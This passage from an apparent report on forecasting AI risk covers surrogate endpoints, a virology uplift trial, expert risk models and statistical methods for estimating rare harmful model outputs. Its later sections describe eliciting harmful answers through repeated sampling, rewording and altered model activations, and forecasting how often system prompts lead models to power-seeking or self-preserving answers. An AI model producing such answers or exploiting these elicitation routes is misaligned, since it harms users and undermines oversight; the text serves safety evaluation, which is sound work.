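The correlation between irregular beats and death was real, but it didn't show what would happen when a drug changed the beats. In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter test. Let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate and T the outcome that matters. The surrogate should satisfy

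P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

Once we know a patient's value on the surrogate, knowing which treatment they received should not improve our prediction of the outcome. The treatment's whole effect then passes through the surrogate. Encainide and flecainide fail this test because they harmed patients in some way that the count of irregular beats did not capture.

Prentice's condition is hard to confirm, since a trial can fail to detect a remaining effect simply because it is small. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000) therefore compared results across many trials. They separated the association between surrogate and outcome in individual patients from the association between treatment effects, which for trial i has the form

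effect on outcome in trial i = a + b × (effect on surrogate in trial i) + error

The trial-level R² is the share of the variation across trials in treatment effects on the outcome that is explained by treatment effects on the surrogate. It can be low even when the surrogate and the outcome are strongly associated among patients. Each trial supplies one point for the regression line, and a prediction for a new drug needs a prediction interval.

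A series of uplift trials with different models could show whether models with higher benchmark scores also give people more help. High correlations between benchmarks are a poor substitute for these trials, because the scores all come from models working alone. For example, a clearer interface could help beginners a great deal without changing any score.

#### A bias that more records do not remove

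Medical costs are a common proxy for medical need. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues audited an algorithm that used predicted costs as a risk score to select American patients for extra care. Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, because the health system spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs.

Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, reanalysed that audit. Costs wrongly marked 37% of patients without high need as having it, and missed 38% of the patients who did. With α for the first error rate and β for the second,

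share with high costs = (1 − β) × true share + α × (1 − true share)

If 20% of patients truly have high need, and high costs appear in 62% of them and 37% of the rest, then 42% of all patients will have high costs (0.62 × 20% + 0.37 × 80%). The standard error of this figure is 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 records and 0.05 points with a million. Adding records makes the estimate more precise, but it remains more than twice the true rate of high need.

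A forecaster who knows both error rates can solve the equation for the true share. In this example, the forecaster subtracts 0.37 from 0.42 and divides the result by 0.25. Dividing by 0.25 also multiplies the sampling error by four. Learning the error rates requires measuring need directly for at least some patients, and collecting more cost records cannot replace those measurements.

The error rates also depended on whether patients were enrolled in the programme. Among enrolled patients, 64% of those without high need had high costs, and only 13% of those with high need did not. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that closer medical supervision raised the enrolled patients' costs. If 20% of each group truly had high need, 69% of enrolled patients would have high costs, compared with 42% of unenrolled patients. Someone who judged the programme by its patients' costs might conclude that it made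 them sicker. Counts of reported AI incidents could mislead in the same way, because closer monitoring finds more incidents even when harm is unchanged.

### Virology scores and a laboratory trial

Biology offers a rare chance to compare high benchmark scores with results from a trial with people. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of practical questions about laboratory methods and what went wrong in an experiment. Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer is correct only if it includes every correct statement and no incorrect ones.

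Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for the 107 questions in the July 2026 version that need no images. Human experts scored 21.1%. Of the 13 open models tested, whose weights anyone can download, GLM-5.2 scored highest at 56.4%, and Beam scored 52%. For a score near 50%, the standard error on a test of this length is roughly 5 points. Luck in the choice of questions could therefore explain the difference between the two models, but not their lead over the experts. On a related test about human pathogens, all 13 models scored between 48% and 61%, above an expert reference score of 31%.

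Other results are similar. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, publishes a dashboard of scores for models from nine companies, covering more than three years. Leading models have exceeded its human-expert baselines. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that most public multiple-choice tests in this area had quickly become saturated, so they can no longer distinguish between the newest models.

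Reflection AI cautions that the virology test does not measure whether a model improves a person's laboratory work. The company rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited" even though Beam had the highest score on the pathogen test. The rating reflects how much risk a model adds beyond similar open models, so a high score has little effect on the rating if other models score nearly as high. If each new model was only slightly more capable than the last, every release could be rated "Limited" while the total risk grew.

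#### What the trial's range leaves open

Hong and colleagues chose the AI models for their laboratory trial partly for their scores on the Virology Capabilities Test. Only nine people completed the core tasks (5.2% of those with AI models and 6.6% of the others), so the researchers also combined the results of all five laboratory tasks in a Bayesian analysis. They designed this analysis after seeing the data. They estimated that access to AI models multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. This interval describes a different quantity from the earlier interval for completing the core tasks, although their upper ends match.

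According to this analysis, there is a 2.5% chance that the models multiplied success on a typical task by more than 2.62. The interval includes both no effect and a doubling. The researchers put the probability of any benefit at 85.5%. If the distribution is roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the probability that the models at least doubled the success rate is about 13%. The trial therefore doesn't establish either that AI gave novices no help or that it multiplied their success by 1.42.

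The same analysis gave a ratio of 1.32 for the whole core sequence, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. Even at the upper end, only about 15% of such novices would have finished within eight weeks.

The trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect on the core tasks. The researchers calculated afterwards that a trial of this size would have reached statistical significance only 36% of the time if the models had doubled the odds of completion, and 73% of the time if they had tripled the odds.

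Partial progress provides more data than completion. The researchers divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the group with AI models reached the step. In that group, 68.8% succeeded in growing human cells, compared with 55.3% of the others (p = 0.059), and they succeeded about six days earlier. The difference was larger and statistically significant among participants who attended nearly every session, but that comparison leaves out people who dropped out, so it loses some of the protection against bias that random assignment provides. These results suggest that the models helped people get started, but the evidence that they helped people finish is weaker.

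How far the interval applies to an actual attack is a separate question. Several features of the trial could make it understate the help available to an attacker:

- The participants were novices, and an experienced biologist might ask better questions and recognise wrong answers.
- They received four hours of training in using AI models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for the models to examine.
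- The models dated from the summer of 2025 and had no specialised biology software connected to them.

Other features of the study could make it overstate that help. The researchers supplied an equipped laboratory and simplified some tasks, and participants never had to join the steps into one continuous project. The models also ran without the safety classifiers that block some dangerous requests. The credible interval doesn't account for any of these differences. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, and expect both models and users to improve.

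The gap between test scores and laboratory results may have causes other than incorrect advice from the models. Experts wrote the benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. People may learn a technique better by seeing it than by reading about it. If so, a text-only benchmark would overestimate uplift for novices no matter how many questions it had.

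### Risk models built on expert judgement

Since direct evidence on harm is so scarce, some researchers ask experts to supply the missing numbers. Murray and colleagues and Barrett and colleagues took this approach to AI-assisted cyberattacks in 2025. A risk model of this kind usually works as follows:

1. Describe one type of attacker, target and attack, and divide the attack into steps.
2. Estimate the harm without AI from past incidents and expert opinion.
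3. Show experts which benchmark tasks a model can solve, and ask for a range for each factor in the calculation when attackers have that model.
4. Turn each range into a probability distribution.
5. Draw a value for every factor, calculate the harm, and repeat thousands of times.

The spread of the results gives a range for total harm, and comparing the results with the estimate without AI gives the model's contribution. This procedure makes the assumptions visible, so critics can dispute each number separately. But the step from a benchmark score to a change in, say, the number of attackers still rests on opinion.

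As an invented example, suppose that experts give these estimates for one kind of cyberattack in a year.

| Factor | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 32 to 320 |
| Attempts per attacker | 10 | 3.2 to 32 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 1.6% to 16% |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $0.32 million to $3.2 million |

Multiplying the central estimates gives $50 million. Each range spans a factor of 10. On a logarithmic scale, products become sums, and if the factors are independent, their variances add. Four equal variances give a standard deviation twice that of one factor, so the 90% range for total damage is twice as wide on the logarithmic scale. It spans a factor of 10², or 100, from $5 million to $500 million.

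The factors may not be independent. If a model is more useful to attackers than its benchmark score suggests, more people may use it, they may make more attempts and more of those attempts may succeed. When all four factors move together perfectly, their widths add directly and the range spans a factor of 10⁴, or 10,000. With a correlation of ρ between every pair of factors, the span is

10^(2√(1 + 3ρ))

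| Correlation between factors | Span of the 90% range | Average damage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 times | $133 million |
| 0.5 | about 1,450 times | $580 million |
| 1 | 10,000 times | $2.5 billion |

The central estimate is $50 million in every row. The average is much higher because rare combinations of large values dominate it, and correlation makes those combinations more common. A government deciding how much to spend on prevention would care about the average, so it could spend far too little if it assumed independence without checking. Running more simulations would not reveal the mistake. Correlations can be negative, which narrows the range. For example, defenders may respond to a surge in attacks, so that a smaller share of attempts succeeds.

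The experts' ranges may be wrong. Before the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, subject-matter experts and forecasters with strong records predicted that 12% of novices would complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 27% with AI models as well. The trial's designers had assumed 18.8% and 40.4% when they chose the sample size. Both groups' figures were well above the actual rates of 6.6% and 5.2%, and both groups expected the models to more than double the success rate. This is a single case, but risk models rely on experts for this kind of number.

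### Rare failures among many uses

Some harm comes from rare model behaviour, such as giving dangerous instructions that safety training normally prevents. A model may pass every test and still do this many times once millions of people use it.

Suppose a model produces no harmful answer in 1,000 independent tests. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^1000. Setting that equal to 5% gives p = 0.3%, which is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. A common shortcut for estimating this bound is to divide 3 by the number of tests. At the upper bound, 10 million uses would produce 30,000 failures.

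| Tests with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in 10 million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

The true rate could be far lower than the bound, or zero. But test results alone can't show this unless evaluators run more tests than there will be uses. The bound also assumes that the test queries resemble real ones.

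#### Extending the tail

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each test. A pass or a fail is a single result, whereas the chance that a given query produces the behaviour can be anything from 0 to 1. A query that has failed to produce a harmful answer so far may have a chance of one in a million or one in fifty. The researchers call this the elicitation probability, p, and use its highest values in a small set of queries to forecast the highest value in a much larger set. The method has four steps:

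1. Estimate p for every query, either by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability that the model gives to a particular answer.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p).
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit the line log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ.
4. Find the score at which the line gives a share of 1/n, and convert it back into a probability. This is the forecast for the riskiest of n queries.

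The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the upper tail approaches one of a few standard shapes, and the researchers assume the one called the Gumbel distribution.

In an invented example, the top 1% of test queries have a p of at least 10⁻⁶, and the top 0.1% have a p of at least 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, when the fraction of queries shrinks by a factor of ten. Under a straight-line extrapolation, each further factor of ten reduces it by another third, to 2.67 for the top query in 10,000 and 1.78 for the top query in 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 queries would then produce the behaviour about 1.7% of the time, although no query in the test did so more than about once in 10,000 attempts.

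The forecast is sensitive to the few queries at the top, and in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 0.1% is a single query. If the value for the top 0.1% had been 10⁻⁴·⁵, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 0.3%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. An AI model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast how risky the riskiest query would be among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They compared their forecasts with those of a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of 10.

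| Forecast | Average error, tail method | Average error, bell-curve method |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50. The researchers also report that their forecasts of the riskiest query were within a factor of 10 of the truth 72% of the time. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. A typical forecast was therefore useful, but some were very wrong, and the method does not give a range that would help users tell which ones. For safety purposes, it is better to overestimate risk than to underestimate it, and the method underestimated it 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell-curve method.

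Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a key term. The average error for the riskiest query was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, and the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether any query would produce the behaviour more than half the time. In another experiment, the method predicted how often system prompts, the standing instructions that set up a model for a job, would lead the model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. These forecasts were also fairly accurate, though such answers may not reflect how a model acts in open-ended work.

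#### Cheaper estimates and different wording

Sampling whole answers is expensive when harmful ones are rare. If a query produces one in 10,000 attempts, 500 samples will contain none 95% of the time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, solve this with importance sampling. They alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more readily, then weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to produce it:

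estimated probability = average of h × (probability under the original model / probability under the altered model)

Here h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful answer, each occurrence of that answer counts as one thousandth. The method needed only 500 samples to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. It requires access to the model's weights and depends on another AI model to judge which answers are harmful.

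Angell and colleagues also asked five small open models the same 313 harmful questions up to 10,000 times each. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the questions. After 10,000 samples, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. The models' order also changed with the number of samples per question, as Llama-3.1-8B answered fewer questions harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B in small samples but more after 1,000.

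Ordinary changes in wording mattered even more. An AI model wrote 25 versions of each question that kept its meaning and used no tricks. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19% with the worst version. This is an extreme case because it compares the original with the worst version, but shifts of several powers of ten were common. A test that uses one wording per question can therefore miss most of the risk.

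The researchers then used 30% of the reworded questions to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But they split the reworded questions at random, so almost every original question had versions in both groups. The result shows that the method can predict risk for new wordings of familiar questions, which is easier than predicting it for questions on new subjects.

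Real deployments differ from all these experiments in scale and in the people who use them. Jones and colleagues forecast for deployments at most 1,000 times larger than their test sets, while popular models receive billions of queries a day. They also drew test and deployment queries from the same source, whereas actual attackers change their approach when a request fails, and ordinary users find new uses as models improve. A beta test with real users would make the test queries more realistic but would still miss queries that people have yet to think of.

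## Which uncertainty more data can reduce

More data narrows a forecast's range only if it reduces the main source of uncertainty. Random error usually shrinks with the square root of the number of independent observations, so halving it takes four times as many. Collecting more of any one kind of data also stops helping past some point.

| Kind of data | What shrinks | How fast | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
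| More questions | Luck in the questions and answers | Halves with four times as many | Wrong answer keys, shared test conditions |
| More attempts per question | Luck in the answers | Halves with four times as many | Luck in the choice of questions |
| More models | Error in the fitted line | Halves with four times as many | Scatter of single models around the line |
| More training runs | Error in the average result of a training method | Halves with four times as many | Luck in the next run |
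| A wider range of models | Error in the slope | Halves with twice the spread | Uncertainty beyond the strongest existing model |
| New predictors | Remaining variation | No general rule | Differences that no recorded predictor explains |
| Direct observations of the target | Error in the step from proxy to target | Sampling error halves with four times as many | Differences between the observed cases and the forecast ones |

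### Questions and attempts

Questions are often the cheapest data to add, but faults in them soon limit how much adding more can reduce uncertainty. METR estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. A model with a 1% failure rate would fail only about three of those 300. Ten bands would need about 3,000 tasks, and METR's current suite has about 230.

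The task set would also need an error rate far below 1%. If 2% of the tasks were broken, the best possible score would be 98%, and every model's estimated 99% horizon would be zero however many tasks METR added. The tasks would need to be diverse because a large set of similar tasks could miss the kind that causes a model to fail in actual use.

More tasks can also reduce uncertainty about the shape of a curve. METR would prefer a more flexible success curve than the logistic one, but considers the task suite too small to fit more than a couple of extra parameters.

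Extra attempts at the same questions do not reduce what Wang calls data noise, so adding new questions is better when they are available. In Miller's example, where the data variance is 1/12 and the prediction variance is 1/6, answering 1,000 questions once each gives a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. Answering 100 questions ten times each takes the same number of attempts but gives a standard error of 3.2 points.

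### Models and training runs

Data on more models make the fitted line more precise and give a better estimate of how widely individual models scatter around it. In the invented example, the 95% interval for the standard deviation of the real differences ran from about 3 to 10 points with 25 models. With 100 models and the same observed scatter, it would narrow to about 4.4 to 7.5 points. The forecast range might hardly change, but the forecaster would have better grounds for it.

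Choosing models with more varied test scores can reduce uncertainty about the slope almost as much as testing many more models. For models that score 30 points above the average, the range for their average trial score was ±10.7 points. If the 25 models' test scores had a standard deviation of 20 points instead of 10, this range would fall to ±6.1. Testing 100 models with the original standard deviation would reduce it to ±5.0. More varied scores also make it easier to see whether the line bends, but the sample can't include models stronger than those that exist.

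Repeated training runs help estimate how likely a result is, but they don't make the next run's result predictable. In the earlier example, where 60% of runs score 90% and the rest score 10%, 80 runs would estimate the chance of success with a standard error of 5.5 percentage points, and 320 runs would halve that error. The next run could still score near either 90% or 10%. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) gives a similar example: experiments can narrow the estimate of a detector's false alarm rate but can't predict when the next false alarm will occur.

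### New predictors and the target itself

The square-root rule doesn't apply to new predictors, and a single good one can narrow the range more than thousands of extra questions. A starting level for each model family was one such predictor in the work by Cai and colleagues. But every predictor adds at least one number to estimate, so with few models, a useless predictor makes the range slightly wider.

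Correcting a biased proxy, such as medical costs, requires direct measurements, which are expensive and also subject to the square-root rule. Suppose Hong and colleagues had run their laboratory trial with 612 novices instead of 153 and found the same completion rates. The 95% interval for the ratio of the rates would have narrowed from 0.24–2.62 to roughly 0.44–1.44, which would rule out a doubling. The larger trial would still have tested only novices using models from the summer of 2025.

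### The invented example with more data

For a new model with an average test score, the 95% range for the underlying success rate was ±13.3 points. The variance behind this range had three parts: 34 left over after subtracting the error in both tests, 5 from error in the cheap test and 2.6 from error in the fitted line. The table shows how the range changes with more data if the true leftover variance is 34.

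| Data | Variance | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 25 models, 280 test questions, 100 trial tasks | 41.6 | ±13.3 points |
| 400 trial tasks instead of 100 | 40.8 | ±13.2 points |
| 1,120 test questions instead of 280 | 37.8 | ±12.7 points |
| 100 models instead of 25 | 39.6 | ±12.5 points |
| Unlimited models, questions and tasks | 34 | ±11.4 points |
| The same, plus a predictor that explains half of the rest | 17 | ±8.1 points |

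The longer trial barely helps in estimating the underlying success rate, because that rate doesn't include luck in the trial, and the extra data only makes the line a little more precise. The longer trial would be well worth having for predicting the next trial's score, because it would narrow the range for that score from ±16.9 to ±14.2 points.

Testing 100 models leaves more variance than using 1,120 questions, but it gives a narrower interval. The extra models give the forecaster a better estimate of the scatter, which lowers the multiplier in the interval from 2.07 to 1.98. The lower multiplier accounts for more than half of the narrowing from the extra models.

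Unlimited data of the existing kinds would narrow the interval by only about a seventh. How narrow it could get is also uncertain, because the remaining variance could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 96, which corresponds to intervals from about ±6 to ±19 points. A forecaster with 25 models cannot tell which end of that range is closer to the truth.

The new predictor might be the amount of similar work in each model's training data. It removes half of the remaining variance, which narrows the range by 29%, because the range's width is proportional to the square root of the variance.

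Evaluators could, however, give the new model the 100-task trial, but only if it has already been trained. The result would have a 95% range of ±9.8 points, narrower than the ±11.4 points of a forecast based on unlimited data from other models. Combining the trial result with the forecast would give about ±8 points.

### What "irreducible" means

A new predictor halved the remaining 34 units of variance, which a forecaster who stopped at ±11.4 points might have called irreducible, or aleatoric. Writers on uncertainty disagree about what to conclude from cases like this.

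#### A label that depends on the modeller

In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call uncertainty in engineering models of risk epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory (or "aleatoric") otherwise. By this definition, the 34 units were aleatory until someone thought of the predictor.

They still consider the distinction useful. It shows which uncertainties further work might reduce and helps modellers notice when errors are linked. Suppose a forecaster uses the same fitted line to predict the average success rate of 100 new models with average test scores. The scatter of individual models mostly cancels out, leaving a variance of 0.39. Error in the line shifts every prediction the same way, so its variance stays at 2.6. Together, they give a standard deviation of 1.7 points. Treating the full variance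 of 41.6 as independent between models would give 0.6 points and make the forecast look nearly three times as precise as it is.

Engineers still use both terms. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) notes that the two kinds of uncertainty often coexist and interact. Wind loads on a building vary by chance, for example, but Li and colleagues point out that engineers estimate the pattern of that variation from records, and more records improve the estimate.

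Before a training run, a developer usually cannot predict what a particular seed will do, so uncertainty about its effect is aleatory. After the run, testing can reveal the model's ability, so the same uncertainty becomes epistemic. People may also differ in how uncertain they are at the same moment. University of Dundee's *Types of uncertainty* describes a roulette wheel that has already stopped at 10. A player who hears that the number is even has less uncertainty than one who has heard nothing. Similarly, a developer may have tested a new model thoroughly while outside forecasters know only its size. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's account can easily accommodate these differences, but only if each forecaster states what they know and when they knew it.

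#### Two words for too many quantities

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2025) argues for replacing the two terms, at least in machine learning. Researchers use them for a model's uncertainty about its predictions, the amount by which more data would reduce that uncertainty, the accuracy of the predictions, and the spread of the data. These four quantities can differ, so two terms cannot distinguish them all.

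Their alternative starts from a decision and a loss, which is the cost of choosing badly. Uncertainty is then the loss that a person expects from the best choice available under their current beliefs:

uncertainty = expected loss of the best action, given current beliefs

If the action is to name a single number and the loss is the squared error, the best action is to name the mean and the uncertainty equals the variance. The reducible part is the expected fall in uncertainty as the data increase without limit:

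reducible part = uncertainty now − expected uncertainty after unlimited new data

The amount of uncertainty that more data can reduce has a definite value only after someone specifies the loss, the method of learning from data and the policy for collecting data. In the invented example, changing only the collection policy changes the split between the uncertainty that more data can reduce and the uncertainty that it can't.

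| What the forecaster may collect | Reducible variance | Irreducible variance |
|---|---|---|
| More models, questions and trial tasks | 7.6 | 34 |
| The same, plus the new predictor | 24.6 | 17 |
| Unlimited trial tasks for the new model itself | 41.6 | 0 |

Whether more data is worth collecting also depends on the loss. A company that needs a success rate of only 30% has little reason to collect more, because the existing range of 37% to 63% is already above that.

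Because nobody has unlimited data, Bickford Smith and colleagues recommend estimating the benefit of a specific amount. For example, going from 25 to 100 models would reduce the variance by about 2, and the forecaster can compare that gain with the cost of the extra data. TU Delft's *Uncertainty Classification* likewise notes that more measurements of a river's width reduce uncertainty, but that eventually it is better to accept a probability distribution than to pay for more.

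Under this approach, forecasters consider the policy for collecting data instead of what kind of uncertainty training seeds cause. Tests on the finished model can reveal the effect of its seed, which tests on other models cannot do before that seed is used. The weakness is that forecasters must predict the new data, normally with the same forecasting model whose reliability is in doubt. Bickford Smith and colleagues acknowledge this and insist on checking predictions against outside evidence. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) offers a related scheme that includes a bias term in the measure of risk, so that confident but wrong beliefs do not count as low risk.

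#### Definitions that contradict each other

Researchers also disagree about how to define each term. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a blog post published by the machine-learning conference ICLR, considers a learner that has ruled out all but two possibilities, that an event is certain to happen or that it is certain not to. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum for researchers who measure it by how much the remaining possibilities differ, but close to zero for those who measure it by how many remain.

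Some training seeds create almost this situation. After a run, but before anyone tests the model, a forecaster may know only that it will score near 90% or near 10%. Epistemic uncertainty is then high under the first definition and low under the second, although the forecaster's knowledge is the same. Reporting "low epistemic uncertainty" without a definition could therefore badly mislead a reader.

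Definitions of aleatoric uncertainty also conflict. One includes all the uncertainty that would remain if the chosen type of statistical model had unlimited data. Another includes only the variation that no statistical model could explain from the available inputs. Suppose, as before, that the misfit of the straight line accounts for 9 of the 34 units. Those 9 units are aleatoric under the first definition, because data from more AI models would not remove them, but not under the second, because fitting a curve would remove them.

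Researchers have also had trouble measuring the two kinds of uncertainty separately. According to ICLR Blogposts, Mucsányi and colleagues compared paired estimates from twelve methods and found rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999. Correlations this high give little evidence that the paired estimates measure different things. The article supports keeping both terms as rough descriptions if writers immediately explain which uncertainty they mean and what they want to do about it.

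#### More data or different data

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data can reduce and a part that requires data from a different source. In the paper's main example, a hidden coin flip determines the answer in region B but has no effect in region A, and all the data come from A. Even a million more observations from A would provide no information about the answer in B, but a single observation from B would determine it.

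Benchmark scores and uplift can be related in a similar way. Unlimited scores from models working alone may never show how much those models help a novice, whereas a small trial with people provides some evidence. Real cases are rarely as clear as Young's example, in which one kind of data is entirely useless. Young also considers data of which a small share comes from the right region. Roughly, the sample helps only if it contains at least a few cases from that region. If one in 10,000 records shows a person using a model for the task of interest, a set of 1,000 records will probably contain none.

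Young's distinction helps a forecaster decide how to reduce uncertainty. In the invented example, more data of the same kinds could reduce 7.6 of the 41.6 units of variance, and the new predictor could reduce another 17. The remaining 17 may come from luck in training, or a predictor that nobody has proposed might explain them. The forecaster should describe them as unexplained, since nothing in the data shows that they are irreducible.

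### What the public record lacks

Some of the data that would help most are missing from the public record. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) audited evidence published up to 12 August 2026 on 62 AI systems, 27 of them closed and 35 with openly available weights. The audit is a single-author preprint, and Costa chose the systems, so its percentages do not describe all AI models. Developers may also have fuller private records.

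Only seven of the 62 systems have both an estimate of training compute and a METR 50% horizon. All 35 open systems have a compute estimate, but none has a METR horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 26 have a horizon but only eight have a compute estimate, and none of those eight is from 2026. A forecaster who fits horizons to compute must therefore rely on seven closed systems, most of them older. Assuming that the missing values are random would be hard to defend, because they depend on whether a system is open and when it was released. Measuring the horizons of seven open systems would double the number with both values.

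The measurements also come from few sources. Costa counted 71 quantitative results, of which 52 (73%) came from METR's time-horizon programme. These 52 share tasks and methods, so they may share errors that further results from the same programme would not reduce. Suppose each result has an independent error with a variance of 4 and a shared error with a variance of 1. The average of 52 results from one programme then has a variance of 1.08, and adding more results from that programme could not bring it below 1. If two programmes with unrelated shared errors supplied 26 results each, the variance would be 0.58.

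Evaluators replace their tests as models improve, which creates a further problem for long trends. Costa compared the horizons of seven systems on METR's previous suite and on Time Horizon 1.1, using logarithmic scales. A slope of 1 would mean the new suite multiplied every horizon by the same factor. The fitted slope was 1.206, with a 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390, so a tenfold difference on the old suite became about a 16-fold difference on the new one. At that slope, growth that doubled horizons every 158 days on the old suite would double them every 131 days on the new one.

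Seven systems are too few to determine this slope precisely. Leaving out one system at a time gave values from 1.13 to 1.28. The calculation also treats the old horizons as exact. Random error in them would flatten the line, so the true slope could be steeper. Costa found that such a small comparison has an 80% chance of detecting that a slope differs from 1 only if it differs by at least about 25%.

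Costa made the same comparison for six systems that had taken both MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope was 0.98 on a logit scale but 1.31 with raw percentages, so whether the new test stretches the differences between systems depends on the scale. Detecting a 10% departure from a slope of 1 would take about 23 shared systems for this pair and 31 for METR's suites, if the noise and the spread of scores stayed the same. Evaluators could use fewer systems if they chose them from across the range of old scores. They would have to plan this before retiring the old test, since developers often withdraw older models.

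### When new data should widen a range

A forecaster who narrows the range after every new result is assuming that the curve is right. Sometimes the new result is evidence that it isn't. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% probability to a straight line between test and trial scores and 10% to a line that bends. For very capable models, the two predictions differ by 20 points. The variance due to the choice of shape is

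p(1 − p)d² = 0.1 × 0.9 × 20² = 36

where p is the probability of the bend and d is the difference between the predictions. Several strong new models then produce results that are nine times as likely under the bend. Its probability rises to 50%, and the variance due to shape rises to 100. The range for the next strong model should widen, even though the forecaster has learned something. If further results favour the bend just as strongly, its probability rises to 90% and the variance falls back to 36.

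New data should reduce the total variance on average if forecasters update their beliefs correctly and the truth is among the possibilities they considered, though individual results can still increase it. The epistemic part alone can grow even on average. In one of Young's experiments, it rose by about a quarter as the number of observations went from 2 to 32, because all the observations came from a region where data could not distinguish between two explanations.

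METR's horizons doubled faster among models released since 2024 than over the whole period since 2019. Adding the newer models to a single straight line would reduce the calculated error in its slope, and so narrow a forecast range based on that line. But the newer models are also evidence that the rate of progress can change, so a forecast for several years ahead should have a wider range that allows for another change in either direction.

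Repeated training runs can reveal a missing possibility in the same way. If one run in five fails, the first ten runs will all succeed about 11% of the time. A forecaster who has seen only those ten might forecast a narrow range of scores around 90%. If an eleventh run scores 10%, the range should widen considerably once the evaluators have ruled out a fault in the test software.

Models can agree closely even when uncertainty is high. In one experiment, Young trained groups of eight small neural networks on data that could not answer the question of interest. A common measure of their disagreement fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end, while the true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.368. The networks had all learned the same hedged prediction from the same uninformative data. Forecasters who fit similar curves to the same benchmark scores can agree for the same reason,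 so their agreement does not justify a narrower range.

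## Checking stated ranges against outcomes

Researchers can check whether stated ranges are too narrow by comparing them with what later happened. The basic measure is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the ranges. If a forecaster's 90% ranges are sound, they should contain about 90% of the outcomes over many forecasts.

### Coverage, width and the interval score

High coverage is easy to achieve with useless ranges. A forecaster who predicts that every benchmark score will fall between 0% and 100% is always right. The interval score, which the statistician Robert Winkler introduced in 1972, therefore adds a penalty for misses to the width of the range. For a range from l to u with a stated coverage of 1 − α, it is

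interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from the range to the outcome, or 0 if the outcome is inside)

Lower scores are better. For a 90% range, α is 0.1, so missing by one point adds as much to the score as 20 points of width. Raising the top of the range by one point adds 1 to the score for the extra width, but reduces the penalty by 20 if the outcome is higher still. This improves the expected score only if the forecaster thinks there is more than a 5% chance of such an outcome. The same holds at the bottom, so forecasters get the best expected score by stating the range that they believe leaves a 5% chance on each side.

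In the invented example, the next model's trial score had a standard deviation of 8.2 points around the forecast. If someone used the ±3.3-point band for the line as a 95% range for the next model, the average interval score would be about 156. The proper range of ±16.9 points would average about 38, and an overcautious range of ±30 points would average 60.

### How little a few outcomes prove

Suppose seven of a forecaster's ten independent 90% ranges contain the outcome. A forecaster whose true coverage is 90% would get seven or fewer hits about 7% of the time, and one whose true coverage is only 70% would still get nine or ten hits about 15% of the time. With 100 independent forecasts, the standard error of the observed coverage would be 3 percentage points for the first forecaster, so the two would be easy to tell apart.

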